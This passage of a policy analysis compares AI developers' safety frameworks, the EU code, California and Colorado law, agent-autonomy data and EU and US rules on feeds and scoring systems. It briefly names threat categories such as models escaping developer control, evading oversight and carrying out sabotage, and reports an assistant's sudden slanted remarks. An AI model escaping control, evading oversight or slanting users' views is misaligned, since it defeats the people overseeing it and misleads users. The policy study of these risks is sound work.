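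Anthropic promises to assess its models' risks in public reports every three to six months. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not promise to adopt them on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

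Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and societal impacts research address less severe ones. Researchers such as Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowering conversations, could therefore find a problem across millions of chats without triggering any action under the scaling policy.

### The European code and California's law

All three companies have signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation under the code, although its own framework leaves it out.

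The code's definition of manipulation includes the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The reference to large populations brings it closer to covering aggregate influence than any of the company thresholds. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate campaign, so a company could argue that an unintended slant in its assistant falls outside the definition.

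The code also lists a model's number of users and degree of autonomy as factors that can raise risk. The company still assesses a model, using criteria for acceptable risk that the company itself sets in advance. If the model fails to meet them, the company must reduce the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly. It covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

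The third route therefore requires autonomy, but the first does not, since a chatbot that only explains how to make a nerve agent could qualify. None of the routes covers manipulation, and the single-incident requirement excludes any harm that builds up over millions of conversations. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe particular tests.

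| Framework | Where autonomy counts | Persuasion and manipulation | Main unit tested | Result of reaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Within thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | Outside the framework | Model | Safeguards before release, or during development |
| Google | Automated research and evasion of oversight | Exploratory threshold | Model; for manipulation, people talking to it | Risk review, safety case and tighter security |
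| Anthropic | High-stakes misalignment and automated research | No threshold for public influence | Model and its safeguards | Analysis in public risk reports |
| EU code | Loss of control | One of four risks to assess | Model | Mitigation until the company finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | Crimes and cyberattacks without oversight, and escape | Absent | Chosen by the developer | Duties set out in the developer's own framework |

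### What measurements of agent autonomy record

A company watching for slow effects might start with the data it already collects on how people use its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what such data contain. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The study covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 randomly chosen "tool calls", each a single use of a tool by customers' software.

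In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

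Claude scored the tool calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The two scores did not always rise together. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, though Claude tended to overestimate this. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible.

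None of these figures measures an effect on a population. Suppose an assistant gives ten million people the same slightly one-sided account of a pension reform. If it answers without using a tool, the answers don't count as tool calls. If it searches the web first, they count as ten million separate actions, each with low risk and low autonomy. Adding up the scores wouldn't show whether the answers lean the same way. An email to one customer and a post to a million followers would also each count as one call.

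The researchers could not link customers' requests into sessions or follow a person from one month to the next. They conclude that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully describe it. The same is true of influence, which also depends on how many people use the product and what they ask.

### The case for covering slow harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

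Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that favour automation, and a government that gets its revenue from such companies has less reason to resist. By the time most people object, they may no longer have the economic or political power to reverse the change.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) separates "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In accumulative risks, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. For example, a country might recover from a disputed election if most citizens trusted the same courts and news sources, but not after years of declining trust in them.

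A framework for assessing whether one model could cause one disaster would miss both processes, because each model might pass and the final shock might have nothing to do with AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would arguably meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy, because they expect the loss of control to be permanent. It would be less likely to meet the requirement that the risk be measurable.

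Both works describe possible futures, and neither shows that these processes are happening on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism also depends mainly on AI replacing people, which usually requires more autonomy. A feed whose users choose what to click fits only part of that mechanism, such as the growing role of software in spreading ideas. Kasirzadeh's account fits feeds better, but experiments on live feeds have found small or undetectable effects on polarisation, and nobody has measured how much polarisation a society can withstand. This evidence is a stronger reason to measure slow effects than to halt a model because of them.

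### Reasons to keep autonomy central

Some researchers want frameworks to focus even more on autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. A person can ignore bad advice but can't veto a payment that an agent has already made. This is a good reason for strict controls on agents, but a less convincing one for leaving feeds and scores out of the frameworks, since users can't reject a slant in a feed if they don't notice it, and a loan applicant can't ignore the bank's score.

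Speed also matters, because an autonomous cyberattack could do its damage before anyone responds, whereas a shift in opinion over several months gives journalists, rivals and regulators time to react. Google relies on this difference when it recommends lighter security for manipulation. But the extra time helps only if somebody is measuring the shift, and slow effects can still be hard to undo, as the experiment on X suggested.

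Capability tests give clearer results than studies of influence. A model either breaks into a test network or fails, and engineers can repeat the attempt. An assistant's effect on public opinion is harder to measure because it depends on the topic, the country and what people would have read instead. Experiments with thousands of participants have measured persuasion, but only for the topics and periods the researchers chose.

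The most serious objection to wider frameworks is that a policy covering every social effect might fail to protect people from the worst ones. OpenAI says it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention. If staff had to use the same procedure to examine a biological weapons risk and a slight slant in restaurant recommendations, they could easily neglect the first or treat all the reviews as a formality. A company would also have to decide which changes of opinion are harmful, and many people don't want companies to make that decision.

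Specialised rules leave some AI systems out. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, argue that agents need their own governance. They excluded 389 papers on related technologies, including conversational and traditional AI, from their research review. That is sensible in a review of agents, but a regulator who read only such work would learn little about feeds or chat assistants.

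A company could cover slow effects through a separate, lighter procedure. Google's framework already has "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, with proportionate precautions. Google has so far set none of these levels for manipulation, but says it may add levels for other risks.

### Four checks for aggregate influence

Such a procedure could combine a threshold for reach, a measured effect per user, a check on whether users are moved in the same direction, and monitoring after release. The table applies the first three to invented products that change opinions on a 100-point scale. "Net change" accounts for the direction of each change, while "average size", like performative power, counts only its size.

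| Product | Weekly users | Average size of change | Net change | Total net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a slight slant | 100 million | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 40 million points |
| Campaign chatbot | 200,000 | 9 points | 9 points | 1.8 million points |
| Feed that drives two camps apart | 50 million | 4 points | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a company gives a product one flag for having at least 10 million weekly users, one for changing opinions by an average of at least 2 points, and one for having a net change at least half as large as the average size of the changes. The chatbot falls short on users, the assistant on average change, and the feed on net change. Each product meets the other two criteria, so reviewing every product with at least two flags would catch all three. It would also catch an app that persuades 50 million people to eat more vegetables, so flags should lead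 to a review, not a ban.

Reach is the easiest criterion to check, because companies already count their users and checking it doesn't require agreement on what counts as harm. The EU's AI Act already lets officials consider a model's reach when they decide whether it poses systemic risk, and presumes a high impact once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. OpenAI's examples of changes that require a new assessment include major new features and the release of a model's weights, but not user growth. A reach threshold would miss a risk score that only one parole board uses, and could miss a model that reaches millions of people through hundreds of small apps, unless the developer added their users together.

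Measuring the effect per user requires an experiment, and smaller effects require more participants. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a simple trial needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect, but about 61,000 per group for a 0.4-point effect. A trial the size of Akbulut and colleagues' study, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 points or more. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce these numbers. A product with 100 million users could fill both groups of 61,000 with about 0.12% of its users, if enough agreed to answer questions.

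Even a large trial would miss effects that take years to appear, or that occur only when publishers adapt to a new ranking. It would also underestimate the effect if people in one group influenced those in the other.

The check for shared direction would find a slant too weak for any user to notice. The company would have to choose the topics in advance, so it could miss a slant on a subject nobody thought to test. A trial also can't measure how much the system changed any one person's views, because nobody uses both versions at once. To detect a feed that drives two groups apart, researchers would have to estimate the effect on each group separately, and they might choose the wrong groups.

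Monitoring after release would catch changes that no earlier test could, such as Grok's sudden remarks about South Africa in May 2025. A company could keep a random 1% of users on an earlier version for several months and regularly compare their survey answers with everyone else's. This would work well for detecting a new slant but badly for an old one, because both versions would share it. The surveys would collect users' political opinions, so they would need consent and strict limits on who could see the answers. A developer whose model runs inside other companies' products would also need those companies' cooperation, since Anthropic could not connect its customers' requests into sessions.

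## How laws reach systems that rank or score

Developers choose what their safety frameworks cover, but a law can impose duties on any company that runs a feed or sells a score if the company meets the law's conditions. Some laws apply when software makes or influences a decision about a person, some when a company uses software for a listed purpose such as hiring, and some when a service reaches enough people.

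Two hypothetical systems show how much it matters what triggers a law. One is a video feed that ranks videos by expected watch time and has 50 million monthly users in the EU. The other scores job applicants from 1 to 100. A software company sells it to 200 employers, where a recruiter reads each applicant's score and signs every rejection.

| Trigger | Law | Video feed | Hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|
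| Automated decision | EU data protection law | Probably outside | Inside if employers rely on it strongly |
| Automated decision | California's rules | Outside | Outside if recruiters properly review each case |
| Influence on a decision | Colorado's law | Outside | Usually inside |
| Listed use | EU AI Act's high-risk list | Outside | Inside |
| Number of people reached | EU Digital Services Act | Inside | Outside |

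### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU) usually known as SCHUFA, made it much harder for a bank to argue that its credit scores fall outside the article because an employee signs each loan refusal.

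SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

The court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

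The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The judgment puts the duty to explain the score on the company that has the information. Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

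Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. The judgment also gives no figure for "strongly". A high refusal rate is imperfect evidence too. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores but would have refused 90% anyway because of their incomes, the score changes few outcomes. A better test would compare similar applicants with different scores, as the university admissions experiment did.

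The reasoning should extend to the hiring score. If employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score, the software company may be making the decision, even though the employer sends the rejection. The feed is a harder case because, although it selects videos without human involvement, a single video seldom has a significant effect on a viewer. Article 22 protects individuals against particular decisions, so a platform could slightly change the habits of 50 million people without making any decision that the article covers.

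### California's human reviewer

California's privacy agency approved rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, "substantially replaces" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

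Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it together with anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently. A hiring score falls outside the rules if the recruiter does all of this, but not if she signs whatever the software suggests. If the software discards low-scoring applicants before the recruiter sees them, those rejections have no human involvement, even if she reads every remaining application carefully.

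This gives employers a good reason to take review seriously, though the evidence on whether reviewers catch a model's errors is mixed. It also means that all 200 employers could escape the rules while relying on the same flawed model, if each had an attentive recruiter. Nobody would have to examine how the model affects applicants across the whole market.

Businesses covered by the rules must tell people about the technology beforehand and explain on request how it produced a result. They must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for tools that only assess whether someone can do a job, provided they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Employers would probably claim this exception for many hiring scores.

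California's rules don't cover the video feed because they apply only to significant decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Earlier drafts came closer to covering feeds, but Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025) reports that the final version dropped references to behavioural advertising from the provisions on automated decisions. Small employers may also be exempt, since California's privacy law covers only businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or a large trade in personal data.

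### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). In May, the state replaced the law with a narrower one, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

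Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan, home or public benefit. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking or scoring people. The software doesn't have to decide anything, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't by itself exempt a hiring score from the law.

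An employer must give notice that it uses such a system. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the role the software played. The applicant can then correct factual errors in the data, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Human review is therefore a remedy for people the software has affected, whereas in California a business can use it to avoid the rules.

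The law excludes advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation. It doesn't name social media feeds, but ranking videos doesn't decide anyone's access to a job or a loan. General chatbots are also exempt if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. The exemption depends partly on what people intend, so a manager who asks a chatbot to rank ten CVs might bring it within the law.

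The law also gives a wide exemption to healthcare providers that are subject to federal health privacy law. They mostly need to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The American hospital score that underestimated how ill Black patients were would therefore trigger few of the law's duties.

It is unclear when enforcement will begin. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes a pause in enforcing the earlier law that lasts until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI is to file that request 28 days after the attorney general finishes making rules for the old law or its successor. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January. If he finishes that day and the timetable carries over to the new law, xAI would not have to file until 29 January.

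### How to prove that a score had influence

A rejected applicant can't know what the recruiter was thinking, and the recruiter may not know how much a score affected the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) therefore presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the recruiter saw it before deciding, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can then try to prove otherwise.

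Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It applies even when a recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, so an accurate tool looks more influential than an inaccurate one.

The objection has some force. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 80% of applicants, and a recruiter who ignores it also rejects 80%. Even if their choices are unrelated, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The presumption would apply to all of these cases as long as she had looked at the scores. But the employer can produce evidence much more easily than the applicant can. It could have recruiters record a provisional decision before they see the score, and then count how often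 they change it.

In its August notice, the department proposed two tests for whether a factor is too minor to count. The stricter test would exempt a score only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The other would exempt a score that was not a "substantial factor", and would let an employer argue that independent information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft of 6 October adopted the second test, which the Chamber supports.

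That version could exclude scores that decide individual cases. Suppose an employer gives the interview 90% of the weight and the software's score 10%, and hires anyone with a total of at least 60. An applicant who gets 61 in the interview has 54.9 points from it. If the software gives her 70, her total is 61.9 and she is hired, but if it gives her 40, her total is 58.9 and she is not. The score determines the outcome even though the interview plays the larger role. Across 200 employers, many applicants would be close enough to the cutoff for the score to decide whether they are hired.

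The laws compared so far set different conditions for a score to escape.

| Law | What takes the hiring score outside |
|---|---|
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA judgment | The employer does not draw strongly on the score |
| California | A reviewer understands the score, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision |
| Colorado, under the October draft | The score is not a substantial factor, for example because independent information played a significantly larger role |

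CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, says Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and warns that companies will face conflicting requirements. Crenshaw adds that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. That request is reasonable, since the rules may be finished only days before they apply. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, have urged the state to strengthen the rules.

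Weak enforcement may matter more than the wording either side wanted. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's new duties, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Rejected applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a court would divide liability between the employer and the software's developer according to their fault.

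### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and decisions about public benefits. Developers of listed systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties mostly apply regardless of how much a recruiter, for example, relies on a score.

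Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

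The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, as the hiring score does. The hiring score is therefore high-risk even if recruiters carefully review every application. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt.

This is simpler to apply than California's test and harder to avoid, since the developer can't escape it by pointing to the employer's recruiter. It is also cruder, because the system counts as high-risk whether an employer barely looks at the score or follows it every time, and the developer's costs are the same in both cases. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest.

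Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, does not include social media feeds. It does include systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, but a company that ranks videos by watch time can say it has no such purpose, whatever the effect. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms. Negotiators dropped them from the final Act, leaving such platforms partly to a separate law the EU had already passed.

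The AI Act also bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, whatever the system's purpose. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would find that hard to show for a feed that keeps each viewer watching for a few extra minutes.

### Counting the people a service reaches

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that deals most directly with aggregate influence. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These duties apply without proof that the service made a decision about anyone.

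Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public debate, children and people's mental health. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them, such as changing the ranking. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

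The video feed, with its 50 million users, is clearly covered. The hiring score is not, because the software company sells a tool to employers and does not run a platform for the public. Because the user threshold applies to each platform separately, two platforms with 30 million users each could license the same recommender and both avoid the strictest duties, although the software would reach up to 60 million people.

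The duty to offer an unprofiled feed may achieve less than it seems to. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the political shift associated with switching it on, and most people never change a default. The risk assessments could do more, because a company can look for effects across all its users and on what publishers produce. But the company writes the assessment itself and has an interest in finding that its risks are modest.

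Regulators have begun to apply the DSA to design as well as to illegal content. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over whether its design encourages compulsive use. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that features including infinite scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender breached the law. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it.

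Critics of such laws worry that governments will cite vague risks to "public debate" to pressure platforms into demoting lawful opinions. That danger is greater when a regulator objects to what a feed promotes than when it objects to autoplay or requires an alternative ranking. The distinction is imperfect, since any change in ranking gives some speakers a smaller audience.

Mbioh (2025) argues in *Beyond possessive agency* that the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act all wrongly treat agency as something an individual user possesses and platforms as tools that reflect what users want. In Mbioh's view, agency on YouTube or TikTok arises between the user and the recommender, and the law should govern that relationship.

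This describes Article 22 fairly well, since its protection begins with a decision about one person. It fits the DSA's systemic risk duties less well, since those concern effects on society and apply whether or not a user complains. Mbioh also claims that the gap between what recommenders predict and what users do is now negligible. That is hard to reconcile with how seldom users engage with recommended posts, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it.

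### Recommendation power

Ranking also affects businesses that depend on a platform for customers. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes this effect by combining information power and intermediation power. Information power comes from selecting and ordering the options people see. Intermediation power comes from standing between two groups, such as hotels and travellers, when one depends on the platform to reach the other. A platform has recommendation power when it steers users' choices and thereby allocates the visibility that businesses need.

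Franck and Peitz list sixteen objectives that a platform's recommendations might serve. The benchmark is independent advice, which is what a disinterested adviser would recommend. The other fifteen may pull recommendations away from that benchmark. They include selling the platform's own products, displaying sponsored items, keeping users engaged and exerting ideological influence. Outsiders often can't tell which objective a recommendation serves. A hotel may be at the top of the page because it is the best match for the traveller or because it paid the platform a higher commission.

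The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits some of this influence. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses need in order to reach customers. The usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must not rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from rivals. The European Commission fined Google for this practice in 2017. Gatekeepers also have duties on data and transparency, and must not design their services to evade the rules.

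Franck and Peitz conclude that the DMA "does not regulate recommendation power as such". Its main rule on ranking bars platforms from favouring their own products. Suppose a video feed promotes angry political clips because they increase watch time, and independent creators make all of them. Rivals would have little basis for a complaint under that rule, because the platform has not favoured a product of its own. The same feed could breach the rule by giving slightly better places to the platform's own programmes, even if viewers hardly noticed.

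A general ban on departing from independent advice would be hard to write, because people disagree about what a neutral adviser would show. A platform might also depart from it for good reasons, such as hiding dangerous products. Regulators can judge self-preference more easily because they can compare the platform's own product with a similar rival product.

### Hiring software in court

Existing laws on discrimination and negligence do not require a system to have a minimum level of autonomy before they apply. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was repeatedly rejected. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

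Workday argued that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning a company that acts on their behalf, because they had allegedly delegated the traditional task of screening applicants to it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether software has goals of its own. The judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that merely carries out an employer's instructions, such as a spreadsheet.

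In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but both treat Workday's recommendations as a common practice that may have affected every applicant the software screened. That matters because an applicant who sued one employer over one rejection would find it much harder to show a pattern across the market.

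### Feeds in court

In the United States, legal claims against feeds face two further obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects the platforms' own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

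A few weeks later, a federal appeals court decided *Anderson v. TikTok*, a suit brought by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that had appeared in her feed. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, then recommending the video was TikTok's own act, and Section 230 did not protect it. Other courts have interpreted Section 230 more broadly, so the outcome may depend on where someone sues.

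Other plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by suing over design features, such as endless scrolling and notifications, rather than particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict concerns one person's evidence and does not bind other courts, and judges can set it aside on appeal. It also covered each product as a whole, so the jury did not find that the ranking algorithm alone caused her harm.

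Proving causation is especially difficult when a feed has a small effect on many people. Suppose that 10% of users would have a sleep disorder anyway and the feed raises this to 11%. Among 50 million users, that is 500,000 extra cases. But for any one user with the disorder, the chance that the feed caused it is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. All 5.5 million users with the disorder could lose for lack of proof, even though the feed harmed 500,000 of them. A regulator that can require the company to assess risks across the population does not have to identify which users were harmed.
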